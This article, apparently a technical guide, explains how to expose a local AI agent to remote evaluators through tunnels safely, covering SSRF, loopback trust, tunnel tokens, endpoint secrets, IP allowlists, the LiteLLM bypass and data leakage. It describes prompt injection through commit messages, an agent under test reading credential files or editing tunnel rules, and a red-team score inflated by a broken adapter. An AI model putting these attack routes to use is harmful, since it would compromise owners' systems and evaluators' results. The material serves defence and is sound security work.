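The search produced 17 candidate flaws. An automated check rejected one, and the researchers found one duplicate and four false alarms among the other 16. Precision, the share of distinct accepted candidates that were real, was therefore 73.3% (11 of 15). The researchers also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that a method finds. That score follows from the precision only if recall is 100%. The score therefore counts only flaws that the tool itself proposed, and A2A may have others.

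The 11 findings look sound. For three of them, Lotfi and colleagues built machine-checked models that reproduced the problem and showed that their proposed fix removed it. But they examined the specification and didn't attack running systems. Careful developers can add many of the missing checks to their own servers, such as tying each conversation to the client that started it. The researchers reported the two most serious flaws to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes.

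### Requests to the wrong internal address

Another of the 11 flaws is that A2A doesn't require the agent's server to properly verify the web addresses that callers register for notifications. A hostile evaluator could register an address inside the owner's network and make the server send requests there, an attack known as server-side request forgery.

Any program that forwards requests can have the same weakness. Suppose a forwarder reads the destination from the request, and the owner expects the destination to be http://localhost:8080/chat. The evaluator instead enters http://192.168.1.1, often the address of the router's administration page. The forwarder fetches the page and returns it. The firewall at the edge of the network doesn't block this request, because the forwarder is already inside the network. On some cloud servers, a forged request to an internal address can obtain the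 server's access credentials.

The destination may also come from a setting, as when Confident AI's client forwards requests to a web address that the owner enters on the company's platform. An intruder who took over the owner's account could change the address, and the client would call the new one unless something on the owner's side restricted the destinations. Handler mode avoids this problem because the client calls a function instead of a web address.

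Checking an address once isn't enough if it contains a hostname, because the hostname's owner can point it to a harmless public server during the check and to 127.0.0.1 a minute later. The A2A server in *EREBOTS 4.0* (2026), a framework for building conversational assistants, checks a notification address when the caller registers it and again before each delivery. It then connects only to the IP address that passed the check, so the owner can't redirect the connection by changing the hostname after the check.

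Anthropic and OpenAI restrict which destinations requests can reach. Anthropic's MCP tunnels, introduced as a research preview in *New in Claude Managed Agents*, pass requests only to a permitted range of upstream addresses (those of services behind the tunnel). If the range contains only the agent's address, a forged request can't reach another machine, but if it covers the whole office network, the request can reach any machine there.

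OpenAI's Harpoon exposes only labelled targets. A caller picks a label, such as "test-agent", instead of supplying an address, which it could falsify. For one agent on one laptop, this is better than allowing a range of addresses because the list of targets needs only one entry. A range is more convenient for a company whose internal services often change address.

Neither restriction applies to requests the agent itself makes. If the agent can open web pages, an evaluator can ask it, in a valid message, to open the router's administration page and describe what is there. The owner has to prevent this by limiting the agent's network access.

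### Programs that trust their own machine

Many programs on a developer's machine skip the login for requests from the loopback address (127.0.0.1), on the assumption that the sender is at the keyboard. A tunnel makes this assumption false, because the tunnel client runs on the laptop and delivers the evaluator's requests from that same address. The program then gives the evaluator the owner's rights. The owner may never notice, because everything works without errors.

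Some relays add a header with the caller's real address, but a program can rely on it only if the relay removes any forged header the caller sent. Requiring a secret with every request is simpler and safer. LangWatch's command puts a small program in front of the local port to reject requests without the session's secret. But if the owner uses a different tunnel, the command leaves that program out, and requests go straight to the owner's server. LangWatch warns that such a tunnel must supply its own access control. An owner who changes tunnels to get faster streaming could easily miss that the check is gone.

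Trusting loopback traffic can be unsafe even without a tunnel. MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, runs a helper on the developer's machine that can start other programs. Before version 0.14.1, the helper accepted commands without a login, so a malicious website open in the developer's browser could send it a request and run commands on the machine (CVE-2025-49596). Version 0.14.1 requires a session token and checks which website a request comes from. Microsoft's 2026 AutoJack finding is another case of misplaced trust in loopback traffic.

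AI agents add to the danger because they read text from strangers while running next to programs that trust the local machine. An adapter protects only its own port, and an agent with web access can call the others. Before a test, the owner should therefore list the programs listening on the laptop, close those the agent doesn't need and require a login for the rest.

### How the adapter affects the score

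The adapter also determines what the evaluator measures. In the Vijil test of 2025, Joel Hans's agent first received a security score of 97.56, which he found suspiciously good. According to Vijil's report, the agent had given an unrelated answer when a test asked for GPS coordinates from employees' phones. Hans checked his logs and found that his code ignored Vijil's messages and sent the model the same default prompt every time, so the score was high because the attacks never reached the model.

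After Hans corrected the code, the score fell to 95.51. ngrok reports only one score for each version, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so chance may explain some of the roughly two-point drop. The more worrying result is that an agent that read none of the test messages scored almost the same as one that read them all, so anyone who looked only at the score would have missed the fault.

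The corrected score still depends on how the adapter presents each of Vijil's messages. Hans's code inserts the message under the heading "ADDITIONAL CONTEXT", after the words "User asked:", and then gives the agent its normal task of analysing commits. This fairly tests how the agent responds when a user types something hostile into that field. But the agent also reads commit messages, and in a shared repository an attacker could hide instructions there. None of Vijil's messages reached the agent that way, so the score doesn't cover such attacks.

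An adapter can also give the agent the expected answers. Maxim's sample code sends the expected answer with the question, in a field called "output", and then reads the agent's reply from a field with the same name. The sample uses a public echo service in place of an agent. The service returns whatever it receives, so the code records the expected answer as the agent's reply. An owner who changed only the address would send the agent every expected answer. Confident AI also passes the expected answer to the owner's function when the test has one, while Giskard passes only the messages. For any score that others will rely on, the evaluator should keep the expected answers on its own systems.

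Confident AI can score an agent's use of tools, but it relies on the owner's adapter function to list the tools the agent called. If the function leaves out a call that deleted a file, the agent will appear more careful than it was.

A connection test won't reveal most of these faults. Confident AI's test button confirms only that the function runs and produces an output, so Hans's first version would have passed. A better check is to send a message containing a random number and ask the agent to repeat it. Hans's agent might stick to its commits instead of replying with the number, but the owner could search for it in the log of prompts sent to the model. If the number isn't there, the adapter is dropping the messages.

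## Credentials that open the test session

A test session uses two credentials. Anyone who holds the endpoint secret, which the adapter checks, can send questions to the agent. The tunnel client uses a second credential, the tunnel token, to prove to the relay that it may open a tunnel. Anyone who holds that token can answer questions in the agent's place.

In the Vijil test, the evaluator issued both credentials and delivered them together. Hans didn't have to arrange anything with ngrok, but anyone who intercepted the delivery would have had both.

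### The tunnel token

The relay's operator issues tunnel tokens to its account holders. According to ngrok's *Authtoken ACLs*, the user copies the token from ngrok's website, and a command writes it into the tunnel client's configuration file. ngrok displays the full token only once and keeps no recoverable copy, so an intruder who stole ngrok's records should not be able to open tunnels with them. The copy on the laptop is easier to steal because any program running under the owner's user account, including the agent under test, can normally read the configuration file.

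The client presents the tunnel token when it connects to the relay. A thief with the token can connect from any computer, but the new tunnel leads to that computer and gives no access to the owner's laptop. If the thief also takes over the address that the evaluator calls, the evaluator's requests go to the thief's computer, where the thief can collect the tests and return invented answers. Each request also carries the endpoint secret, so the thief can steal that credential too.

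ngrok lets account holders narrow a token with access rules. A token with the rule "bind:foo.ngrok.app" can open an endpoint only at that address, and one with "bind:*.example.com" only at addresses under example.com. A token without any rules may do everything, so an account holder who creates one and changes nothing gets the broadest permission. ngrok recommends a separate token for each client. In one of its worked examples, ngrok gives each developer a token that can open a single internal endpoint.

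It is hard to restrict a token to one exact address in Vijil's design, because nobody knows the random address until the tunnel opens. An evaluator could generate the random name first, issue a token for that name only, and then start the client. Someone who stole the token couldn't use it to open other tunnels in the evaluator's account, but could still impersonate this one agent, because the token has to permit the agent's address.

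OpenAI divides permissions by action instead of by address. People with the Read and Manage rights can create and edit tunnels, while those with Read and Use can run the tunnel client or select a tunnel when setting up an app. A developer who only has to connect an agent therefore can't change the tunnel's settings. The Use right covers both ends of the tunnel, though, and OpenAI grants it for a whole organisation, not for a single project. An evaluator that copied this scheme and kept all its customers in one organisation would also need rules like ngrok's to stop one customer from opening another's tunnel.

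Anthropic's tunnels for company customers also use a setup key, which is needed to create the tunnel, register a certificate and fetch the tunnel token. The running tunnel doesn't need this key, and Anthropic tells administrators to revoke it as soon as the installation is complete, partly because one of the installation tools keeps a copy in its history. Once the key is revoked, an intruder who finds that copy can't use it to create more tunnels.

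A thief also can't read the traffic in these tunnels with the tunnel token alone. The inner layer of encryption ends at a proxy, a forwarding program on the customer's network that proves its identity with a private key. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* warns that an attacker with both the tunnel token and one of the private keys could impersonate the proxy and read the requests. The token puts the attacker in the path of the requests, and the key lets the attacker decrypt them. An intruder at Cloudflare would already be in that path and would need only the key.

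Requiring two secrets helps little if both are stored in the same place. In one of the standard installations described in Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security*, the private keys and the tunnel token are files in the same folder. In another, the set-up program stores them in a single record. Anyone who can read the folder or the record has both secrets. An owner can at least keep the token out of the folder by supplying it by hand when the tunnel starts.

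### The endpoint secret

The evaluator's server, which sends the endpoint secret, and the program that checks it both need a copy. That program may be the adapter, a proxy in front of the adapter or the relay. Either side can create the secret, as long as it is random and new for each session. The evaluator normally sends it in a header, a labelled line that accompanies a web request. It should not be part of the web address, because servers routinely log addresses.

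Unlike the tunnel token, the endpoint secret is sent with every test message, so a relay that decrypts the messages can read it. Anyone who steals the secret and has the address can do whatever the evaluator can do, without needing the relay account or access to the laptop.

This secret is necessary even when the tunnel is well protected. Anthropic notes that its tunnel carries traffic to the server behind it "but does not authenticate to it", so the server, or the adapter for an agent, still has to check who is calling.

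### Why a random address is not a credential

An owner might rely on the tunnel's random web address to keep strangers out, and guessing one particular address is impractical. If the address contains 12 random hexadecimal digits (48 bits), there are 2^48, or about 281 trillion, possibilities. An attacker who tries 1,000 a second would need about 8,900 years to try them all, and about 4,500 years on average to find the right one.

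The attacker would succeed sooner if any tunnel would do. With 10,000 such tunnels open at any time, the attacker would find the first one after about eleven months on average, and a hundred computers each working at that rate would need three or four days. A relay can prevent this by limiting how many addresses each caller may try.

Leaks are the more serious problem, because people and software don't treat a web address as a secret. Browsers keep it in their history, proxies log it, chat programs fetch it to show a preview, and a colleague may paste it into a bug report. Tools that remove passwords and keys from logs usually don't remove web addresses.

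Some addresses also enter a public record. In 2013 a team at Google developed Certificate Transparency, which Cloudflare describes as a public audit trail of all certificates from public certificate authorities. Its purpose is to expose certificates that an authority should not have issued. Each certificate lists the hostnames it covers, so anyone who watches the records can find new ones. Whether a tunnel's address appears there depends on the set-up:

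- With ngrok, an owner can use an address under their own domain. ngrok can then obtain a certificate for that address from Let's Encrypt, a public authority, so the hostname enters the records.

- Cloudflare's quick tunnels probably stay out. The entries that Cloudflare shows carry the shared name trycloudflare.com, which suggests that a single certificate covers all the random addresses under it. This isn't proof, because a certificate can list more names than its main one.

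- If the evaluator runs the relay and the client connects by WebSocket or long polling, the agent has no public address. Only the relay's hostname appears, and that is no secret.

- A plain SSH tunnel needs no web certificate. If the owner adds one from a public authority so that the evaluator can use an encrypted web address, the server's hostname appears.

- The certificate on the proxy in Anthropic's tunnels comes from an authority that the customer creates, so the public records don't cover it. The tunnel's address would be of little use to a stranger anyway, because Anthropic accepts connections to it only from its own AI model, Claude.

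An address in the records does little harm if the adapter checks a strong secret. An owner who gives a tunnel a fixed name to narrow the scope of its token can therefore accept that the name may become public.

### LangWatch's session secret

LangWatch treats the address of its tunnel as public and creates a separate secret for each session. LangWatch describes what happens when a developer runs its command:

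1. The command generates a secret for the proxy it puts in front of the agent's port, which checks for it in a header named X-LangWatch-Dev-Secret.
2. The command adds this header to the agent's settings on LangWatch's platform. The platform then includes the secret when it calls the agent to run a test, and in no other calls.
3. When the developer stops the command with Ctrl-C, it removes both the proxy and the header.

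The developer never has to copy or store the secret, so it is unlikely to end up in a chat message or a forgotten file. It also stops working when the session ends, which limits the usefulness of a leaked copy. But it can't protect the agent from someone who breaks into the developer's LangWatch account, because the platform would add the secret to any test the intruder started, without the intruder having to read it.

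Two options remove this protection. "--no-auth" turns the proxy off and is meant for servers that already check every request. "--tunnel-url", which lets the owner use another tunnel, also removes the check, though its name doesn't suggest this. In either case, the owner can restore protection by making the agent's server require its own secret, since LangWatch passes the agent's usual login headers through the tunnel unchanged.

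### Bearer secrets, certificates and short-lived tokens

LangWatch's secret is a bearer secret, so anyone who has a copy can use it. Mutual TLS avoids sending a reusable secret. The evaluator's server holds a private key and a certificate. When it connects, it signs fresh data with the key to prove that the certificate is its own. The server never sends the key, so nobody can copy it from a log or the relay's traffic.

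Someone has to issue, distribute and renew the certificates. ngrok offers mutual TLS for its endpoints, but if the relay ends the encrypted connection, the relay also checks the certificate, and the adapter has to rely on the relay to identify the caller. If the encryption continues to the owner's machine, the owner's software can check the certificate.

Workload identity federation takes a different approach, replacing a stored secret with an identity that a program already has. Many cloud platforms give each running program a signed statement of what it is, called an identity token. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains how a program uses one to call Anthropic's API:

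1. An administrator registers the identity provider, the system that signs these statements, and writes a rule that links certain programs to an account at Anthropic.
2. The program gets an identity token from the provider and sends it to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic checks the signature and the rule and returns an access token.
4. The program sends the access token with its requests and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

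The administrator can set the access token's lifetime from one minute to 24 hours; the default is one hour. The access token also cannot last more than twice the identity token's remaining lifetime. A program whose identity token expires in ten minutes therefore gets an access token for at most 20 minutes, even if the rule allows an hour.

| | Bearer secret | Mutual TLS | Short-lived token through federation |
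|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | A copy from a file, a log or the relay is enough | The thief needs the private key, which never travels | A copied access token works, but not for long |
| Replay | Works until someone changes the secret | A recording of an old connection is useless | Works until the access token expires |
| Expiry | None, unless the software sets one | The certificate's end date, often months away | Minutes or hours |
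| Set-up | One random string on each side | A certificate authority, keys and renewals | An identity provider, an account and a rule |

By default, Anthropic lets an identity token that carries a unique number be exchanged only once, so a thief who finds a used one in a log can't replay it. OpenAI runs a similar scheme and lets administrators give the resulting tokens fewer permissions than the account has. One version of OpenAI's scheme combines both methods from the table by requiring the program to send a short-lived token and present a client certificate, so a thief needs the private key as well as the token.

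Under federation, an intruder who controls the identity provider can sign a statement for any program. Federation also goes unused if a company forgets to remove its old API key, because Anthropic's software checks for an ordinary API key first and uses it if it finds one.

The main obstacle for an agent on a laptop is that the laptop usually has no identity provider for its programs. Anthropic suggests manual credentials for customers who lack an identity provider or are only testing. Even where federation is available, it protects only the set-up of Anthropic's tunnels. The customer's software uses a short-lived token to fetch the tunnel token, which then stays on the customer's machine.

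A fresh bearer secret is therefore reasonable for a one-hour test of a single agent, provided it stops working when the session ends. An evaluator with many customers could do better, because its servers probably run on a platform that provides identities. It could send a signed token that names the session and expires after a few minutes, and each owner's adapter could check the signature with a public key. The laptop would then hold nothing that a thief could use to call the agent.

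### The LiteLLM flaw

None of these credentials helps if the program that checks them lets a caller in after the check has failed. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway through which organisations send requests to AI models, had this fault. It can also connect callers to tools over MCP, and Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, traced the flaw to the way it checked them. LiteLLM accepted two kinds of credential in the same header. One was its own key. The other was a login token for an outside service such as GitHub, which LiteLLM would pass on for that service to check. In outline, the code did this:

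```
check the token as a LiteLLM key

if the check fails:
    give the caller an empty pass
    (the token may belong to another service)

continue with the request
```

LiteLLM never verified that the token belonged to another service. Shriki opened a session by sending the single letter "a" as the token. The gateway's settings determined what a caller could do next. If the administrator had made a database tool available to all users, a caller with such a token could run database queries too.

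MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of the flaw, dates from 8 July 2026. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in the record that it knew of no exploitation. By 2 September, CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are using and given federal agencies until 16 September to fix it, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Wiz, the security company that published Shriki's research, also recorded attacks on its decoy servers.

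The repair, which NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026) dates to version 1.84.0, makes LiteLLM refuse doubtful requests that it previously let through. The security company Corgea examined the new code and found that LiteLLM now passes on an unrecognised token only if every tool server in the request uses such logins. It refuses the request if any server does not, or if it can't identify the server. An adapter should likewise refuse a request when it encounters an error, a missing setting or an unfamiliar kind of credential.

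Insecure settings can leave a gateway as open as faulty code can. Of 3,074 LiteLLM installations that Wiz found on the public internet, 9.6% accepted the default master key or required no login at all. If an administrator hadn't set up a login, older versions gave every caller administrator rights. A safer program would refuse to work until someone supplied a credential. According to Anthropic's *Manage tunnels in the Claude Console*, its tunnels accept no connections until the customer has registered a certificate.

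An ordinary connection test would not have revealed the LiteLLM flaw, because a caller with a valid key gets in whether or not the check works. Before a session, the owner should send three requests to the tunnel's public address: one without a secret, one with a wrong secret and one with the right secret. Only the last should reach the agent. The request with the wrong secret is needed to detect a flaw like LiteLLM's, which let in callers without a valid key only if they had sent a token. The requests have to go through the public address because a request to the agent's own port could bypass the proxy that checks secrets.

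## Restricting which network addresses can connect

An address allowlist can stop a stranger even when the program that checks credentials is faulty. Shriki confirmed that attackers could exploit the LiteLLM flaw on hundreds of installations open to the internet. A filter in front of those installations that admitted only known users' addresses would have kept a stranger's one-letter token from reaching the faulty code. Vijil's tunnel has such a filter in addition to the endpoint secret.

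### Address ranges

An allowlist usually contains ranges in CIDR notation, such as 203.0.113.0/24. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, written as four numbers from 0 to 255. The number after the slash is how many leading bits are fixed. The other bits can take any value, so a range ending in /n contains 2^(32−n) addresses.

| Range | Number of addresses | First and last address |
|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.17/32 | 1 | 203.0.113.17 only |
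| 203.0.113.16/30 | 4 | 203.0.113.16 to 203.0.113.19 |
| 203.0.113.0/24 | 256 | 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255 |
| 198.41.192.0/19 | 8,192 | 198.41.192.0 to 198.41.223.255 |

A smaller number after the slash means a larger range. Someone who means to type /32 but leaves off the last digit gets /3, which covers an eighth of all IPv4 addresses.

IPv6, the newer system, uses 128-bit addresses, so a single address is a /128. Even a /64, a common size for one local network, contains 2^64 addresses.

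### ngrok's address rule

ngrok's *Restrict IPs Action* documents a rule called restrict-ips. This policy admits three IPv4 addresses and one IPv6 range:

```yaml
on_http_request:
  - actions:
      - type: restrict-ips
        config:
          enforce: true
          allow:
            - 203.0.113.16/30
            - 2001:db8:1234::/64
          deny:
            - 203.0.113.19/32
```

A caller must match at least one "allow" entry and no "deny" entry. The caller at 203.0.113.17 can connect, but the one at 203.0.113.19 cannot, because a "deny" entry overrides the allowed range that contains it. Callers outside the two allowed ranges cannot connect, even without a "deny" entry.

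ngrok's servers apply the rule before a request enters the tunnel, so the agent never reads a refused message. The refused caller gets the web error 403 ("forbidden"), which confirms that something exists at the address. If the owner puts the rule under "on_tcp_connect" instead, ngrok closes the connection without a web reply.

ngrok also accepts the rule in a third place, "on_http_response". Its documentation says that a refused request never reaches the server behind the tunnel, but that can't be true here, because a response exists only after the server has answered. A refused caller wouldn't see the agent's answer, but the agent would already have run and might have changed files.

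With "enforce: false", ngrok lets every caller through and can log which ones it would have refused. This is useful for testing a new list, but an owner who forgets to change the setting back has no filter. The owner can check that filtering is on by calling the tunnel from a phone using mobile data, which should produce a 403.

ngrok's servers apply the rule, but the rule may be stored on the laptop. Owners can write it in a file that the tunnel client reads, or on ngrok's website for an endpoint managed there. If the agent under test can edit the file, it could remove the rule, and the change would take effect the next time the client started. An evaluator that supplies the tunnel can avoid this by keeping the rule in its own ngrok account.

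An account holder can also limit which addresses clients can start tunnels from, which makes a stolen tunnel token harder to use. This suits a company whose machines share one office address. An evaluator whose customers connect from homes and cafés would have to add each customer's current address at the start of a session.

### What a source address proves

To open an ordinary web connection, a caller has to receive a reply from the relay and acknowledge it. Someone who forged the source address wouldn't get the reply, so a completed connection is good evidence that the caller can receive traffic at that address. It doesn't identify the person or program using the address.

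Other people may be able to send traffic from an approved evaluator's address. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past...*, describes servers that pass requests to American AI models for people the model companies exclude, so the companies receive the relay server's address instead of the user's. Mysterium VPN's *We Made the First dVPN. Then We Built Something Better* advertises a similar service that sends ordinary web traffic through the home connections of more than 30,000 volunteers, switching between them. An allowlist blocks people who use these services only if it includes none of the addresses they connect through.

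Cloud addresses cause a similar problem, because some cloud platforms send many customers' outgoing traffic through a shared pool of addresses. If an evaluator uses such a platform, a rule that admits the evaluator also admits the other customers. ngrok maintains lists of the addresses used by dozens of services, including Amazon's cloud, so that owners don't have to collect the ranges themselves. But a rule that admits all of Amazon's cloud admits anyone who rents a server there. An evaluator should pay for outgoing addresses that only its own servers use, and publish them.

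Dedicated addresses don't stop another customer of the same evaluator. Suppose a stranger finds the address of an owner's tunnel in a bug report:

1. The stranger opens an account with the evaluator.
2. They register the owner's tunnel address as that of their own agent.
3. They start a test with messages they wrote themselves.
4. The evaluator's servers send the messages from a permitted address, and the agent's answers appear in the stranger's account.

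The address rule works correctly throughout this attack, which only the endpoint secret can stop. The evaluator must keep a different secret for each customer and send it only with that customer's tests. It could also ask anyone who registers an address to prove they control the server there by making it return a random string. Anthropic takes responsibility for the equivalent check on its own tunnels, ensuring that its model sends requests only to tunnels belonging to the customer's organisation.

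### Addresses that change

If an evaluator moves its service to other servers, its tests may come from new addresses, which the rule will block. The old addresses are a greater danger, because the cloud provider may give them to another customer while owners still allow them. ngrok offers lists that many endpoints can share, so an evaluator that runs the tunnels in its own account can correct one list instead of asking every owner to edit a file.

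A caller can also alternate between IPv4 and IPv6, because many programs try both and use whichever connects first. If the list contains only the evaluator's IPv4 addresses, ngrok warns that some of the evaluator's requests will fail. As with a relay outage, the scoring software should treat tests affected by these blocked requests as missing, not failed.

ngrok's rule at least refuses an IPv6 caller that the list doesn't mention. An owner who runs a relay on a rented server can have the opposite problem, because some firewalls keep separate rules for IPv4 and IPv6. If the owner restricts only IPv4, anyone with an IPv6 connection may still get in.

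### Addresses in request headers

An owner who wants the address check to be independent of ngrok's settings might prefer to do it in the adapter. The adapter would then have to read the caller's address from a header that the relay adds, usually X-Forwarded-For, because the tunnel client delivers every request from 127.0.0.1.

Callers can also write the X-Forwarded-For header themselves. A stranger at 198.51.100.5 could send "X-Forwarded-For: 203.0.113.17", using an address on the owner's list. Many relays add the real address to the end, so the adapter would receive "203.0.113.17, 198.51.100.5". An adapter that reads the first entry, as some programs do, would let the stranger in. ngrok's rule never uses this header, but an adapter that has to use it should read only the entry its own relay added.

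### Routes that skip the relay

A filter at the relay checks only requests that go through the relay. An agent that listens on 0.0.0.0 may also accept requests from other devices on the same Wi-Fi network. An old port forward on the router, or a second tunnel without a policy, can open the agent's port to the whole internet.

Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, listens only on 127.0.0.1 by default, and its local interface requires no login. If the owner makes the port public, anyone can use the models, copy them or load new ones. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 4,209, or 54.8%. The evidence came from the servers' lists of models. On 1,817 servers, for example, someone had loaded a model from a bare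 IP address instead of a named site. Someone other than the owner had probably used these servers, though some of the traces may come from researchers rather than criminals.

A larger survey appeared in September 2026. According to Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which (about 735) had an HTTP authentication gate. Such a gate normally requires credentials before the server returns anything.

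Some of the other 98% may still be closed to strangers, because many programs have no HTTP gate but show every visitor a login page and check the password afterwards. The security company Intruder tested access more directly by sending the word "Hello" to over 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered without asking for a login. Intruder's test covered only one product, so its result can't replace the 2% figure for AI endpoints in general. Mysterium VPN also sells privacy software, so it benefits from alarming findings about the open internet.

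The total depends heavily on what a survey counts as AI. Censys, a company that scans all public IPv4 addresses, found 267,915 servers with AI-related software in July 2026, over seven times Mysterium VPN's figure and 63% more than in October 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*). Its count includes 113,926 servers running n8n, a tool for automating office tasks that people also use without AI. Censys notes that exposure doesn't prove a server is vulnerable.

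These figures are better evidence about directly open ports than about tunnels. Many tunnels share a relay's IP address, and the relay uses the hostname in each request to choose between them. A scan that tries only IP addresses would find the relay but not the agents behind it. Even an owner with a careful rule at the relay should therefore try connecting to the agent's port from another device on the same network, and from outside at the router's public address.

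### Private channels without an address rule

Palo Alto Networks offers its private channels for testing internal systems as an alternative to opening the customer's firewall to the company's IP addresses. The client connects outwards over a WebSocket, so the agent has no public endpoint for strangers to try. ngrok's rule filters callers at the relay and doesn't open the owner's firewall either, so private channels differ less from this kind of tunnel.

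With a private channel, the vendor uses customer accounts to control who can send tests. An intruder who takes over the owner's account could attack any target the channel serves. The owner can't tell the intruder's tests from legitimate ones by network address, because both come from the vendor. The address rule in the Vijil test has the same weakness, since an intruder in the owner's Vijil account would also send messages from Vijil's permitted addresses.

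OpenAI controls access to its tunnels by organisation, workspace and role. A customer can associate one tunnel with several organisations, each of which potentially gives more people access. Anthropic combines account checks with an address check. Its servers and Cloudflare's authenticate each other with certificates, and the connection also includes "IP validation". The customer doesn't have to maintain the list of allowed addresses, but has to trust the two companies to do so.

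A private channel is preferable for one agent on a laptop if the evaluator can run it well, because it removes the public endpoint. If the tunnel has a public address, the allowlist is worth keeping as a second barrier. ngrok's *Network Security* recommends layering such controls and gives an example combining an address rule with a Google login. An automated evaluator would use an endpoint secret or mutual TLS instead of the login.

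### Where the tunnel client may connect

The owner can also restrict outgoing traffic so that the tunnel client can reach only the relay and the agent. Then, even if someone tampers with the client, it can't send data to an arbitrary server. The agent needs its own network limits, because it may have to reach a model provider and other services.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the destinations their tunnels need:

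| Tunnel | Destination | Port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | api.openai.com, paths under /v1/tunnel/ | 443 | Fetching requests and returning answers |
| OpenAI with mutual TLS | mtls.api.openai.com, same paths | 443 | The same |
| Anthropic | api.anthropic.com | 443 | Set-up and replacement of the tunnel token |
| Anthropic | 198.41.192.0/19 and 2606:4700:a0::/44 | 7844 | Carrying the tunnel's traffic |

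An ordinary firewall can't enforce the path in OpenAI's entry because the path is inside the encrypted part of the request, so the firewall has to permit everything at api.openai.com. A malicious program on the laptop could then upload the owner's files to an attacker-controlled OpenAI account. A company proxy that decrypts outgoing traffic could restrict the path, and OpenAI's client supports such proxies, but the proxy could also read the tests and answers.

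Anthropic's entry covers 8,192 IPv4 addresses and 2^84 IPv6 addresses, all on Cloudflare's network. Other Cloudflare customers run tunnels over the same network, and the firewall can't distinguish one customer's tunnel from another's by address. An intruder could start a second client on the laptop for a tunnel in their own Cloudflare account, connect through the permitted range and make another local port reachable from outside.

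The owner can reduce this risk by running the tunnel client under a separate user account or in a container, and allowing only that account or container to reach the relay's addresses. Other programs on the laptop, including the agent, then can't reach them. The owner can also block the set-up program from reaching api.anthropic.com after set-up, and unblock it when the tunnel token needs replacing.

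## What data still leaves the machine and who can read it

The evaluator needs the agent's answers, so even a tunnel client that can reach only the relay and the agent sends every answer off the machine. Vendors don't always make this clear. Confident AI recommends handler mode to companies that require "nothing inbound and no code hosted by Confident AI", although test inputs come in and answers go out. The part about code is accurate in the narrow sense that the evaluator doesn't host the agent's program, but the agent's answers and error messages may quote code.

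### One question about a private file

Take a sales agent that can search a folder of contracts on its owner's laptop. An evaluator asks which discount the largest customer gets, and the agent replies with a name and a percentage. That one line is the smallest of the copies that result:

| Copy | What it may contain | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's calls to its model | The question and the text of the contract | The model provider |
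| Messages passing the relay | The question and the answer | The relay's operator, if encryption ends there |
| Relay's log | Times and sizes, or whole messages | The operator and users of the relay account |
| Trace of the agent's steps | Search terms and the text of the contract | The evaluator |
| Error report | File paths, sometimes keys | The evaluator |
| Stored transcript | The question, the answer and the verdict | Anyone with access to the evaluator's project |
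| Scoring model's input | The conversation, often with the trace | The company that runs the scoring model |

The agent's calls to its model usually disclose the most data. The model needs the contract to find the discount, so the agent sends it the relevant pages. These go directly from the laptop to the provider, outside the tunnel. This also happens in everyday use, so the owner has presumably accepted it. A test can expose more, however, because hundreds of questions written by someone else may lead the agent to files it rarely opens. LangWatch notes that an agent on a developer's machine "usually has real model provider keys", so these calls go to a real provider on the owner's account.

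Traces, which record each step the agent took, including the tools it called and what they returned, can also leave the machine. With Confident AI's handler mode, the owner chooses whether to send retrieved passages and tool calls along with the answer. LangWatch's *Connect Your Agent* describes a library that runs inside the agent's process, opens the connection to LangWatch and links the agent's trace to the test. If LangWatch calls the agent at a web address, the agent has to report its traces separately, so an owner who inspects only what passes through the tunnel would miss them.

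Withholding traces makes the test less informative. According to LangWatch, its scoring model can then grade only the reply and returns inconclusive results for criteria about tool calls. For example, the evaluator could see that the agent named the right discount but not whether it looked the number up or guessed.

Using a model to score the agent can give another company access to the data. In LangWatch's *Test Your Agent from the Platform*, a "judge model" reads the full conversation and the agent's internal actions before it passes or fails each criterion. If an evaluator rents its judge from another company, that company also receives the contract text in the trace. An owner should ask who runs the judge before the session, since they can't find this out from the laptop.

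Data can also leave before the first test. The fastest way to set up LangWatch is to have a coding assistant read the owner's codebase and install the connection. If the assistant uses a hosted model, it sends that model whatever code it reads. LangWatch tells the assistant to take only the LangWatch API key and server address from the project's settings file, which may also hold database and cloud credentials. This instruction doesn't technically prevent the assistant from reading those other credentials, so a cautious owner would follow the manual steps or move them elsewhere first.

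### What the relay's log keeps

By default, ngrok stores only metadata about each web request and response. An account holder can turn on "Full Capture", which also stores the complete messages. ngrok warns that all team members with access to the account's dashboard can then read them. ngrok deletes captured traffic after 24 hours on free accounts and 72 hours on paid ones, but customers on one plan can buy retention of up to 90 days.

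In the Vijil test, the tunnel ran in Vijil's ngrok account, so Vijil controlled this capture setting. ngrok lets customers delete their data at any time, but the customer here is the evaluator. An owner who wants capture turned off has to have that written into the agreement or run the tunnel from their own account.

ngrok also records the machine's operating system and processor type, as well as the IP addresses at both ends. It keeps a log of account events, such as when a tunnel client starts and stops, indefinitely. A 24-hour limit on captured traffic therefore doesn't erase the record that a session took place.

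### Where the encryption ends

TLS, the standard encryption for web connections, protects data only until it reaches the program that decrypts it, where TLS is said to "terminate". ngrok's *TLS Termination* states that TLS for every HTTPS endpoint terminates at ngrok's cloud service, which encrypts the data again before sending it to the tunnel client. Someone listening on the network on either side of ngrok gets only encrypted data, but ngrok's servers handle the data unencrypted.

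The owner can instead create a "TLS endpoint" and decrypt on the laptop. ngrok's *Agent TLS Termination* gives the procedure:

1. The owner generates a private key and a certificate, which in ngrok's example is valid for 365 days.
2. The owner enters the location of both files in the tunnel client's configuration.
3. The evaluator starts an encrypted connection to the public address, and ngrok's servers pass the encrypted bytes on without opening them.
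4. The tunnel client decrypts the request and hands it to the adapter.

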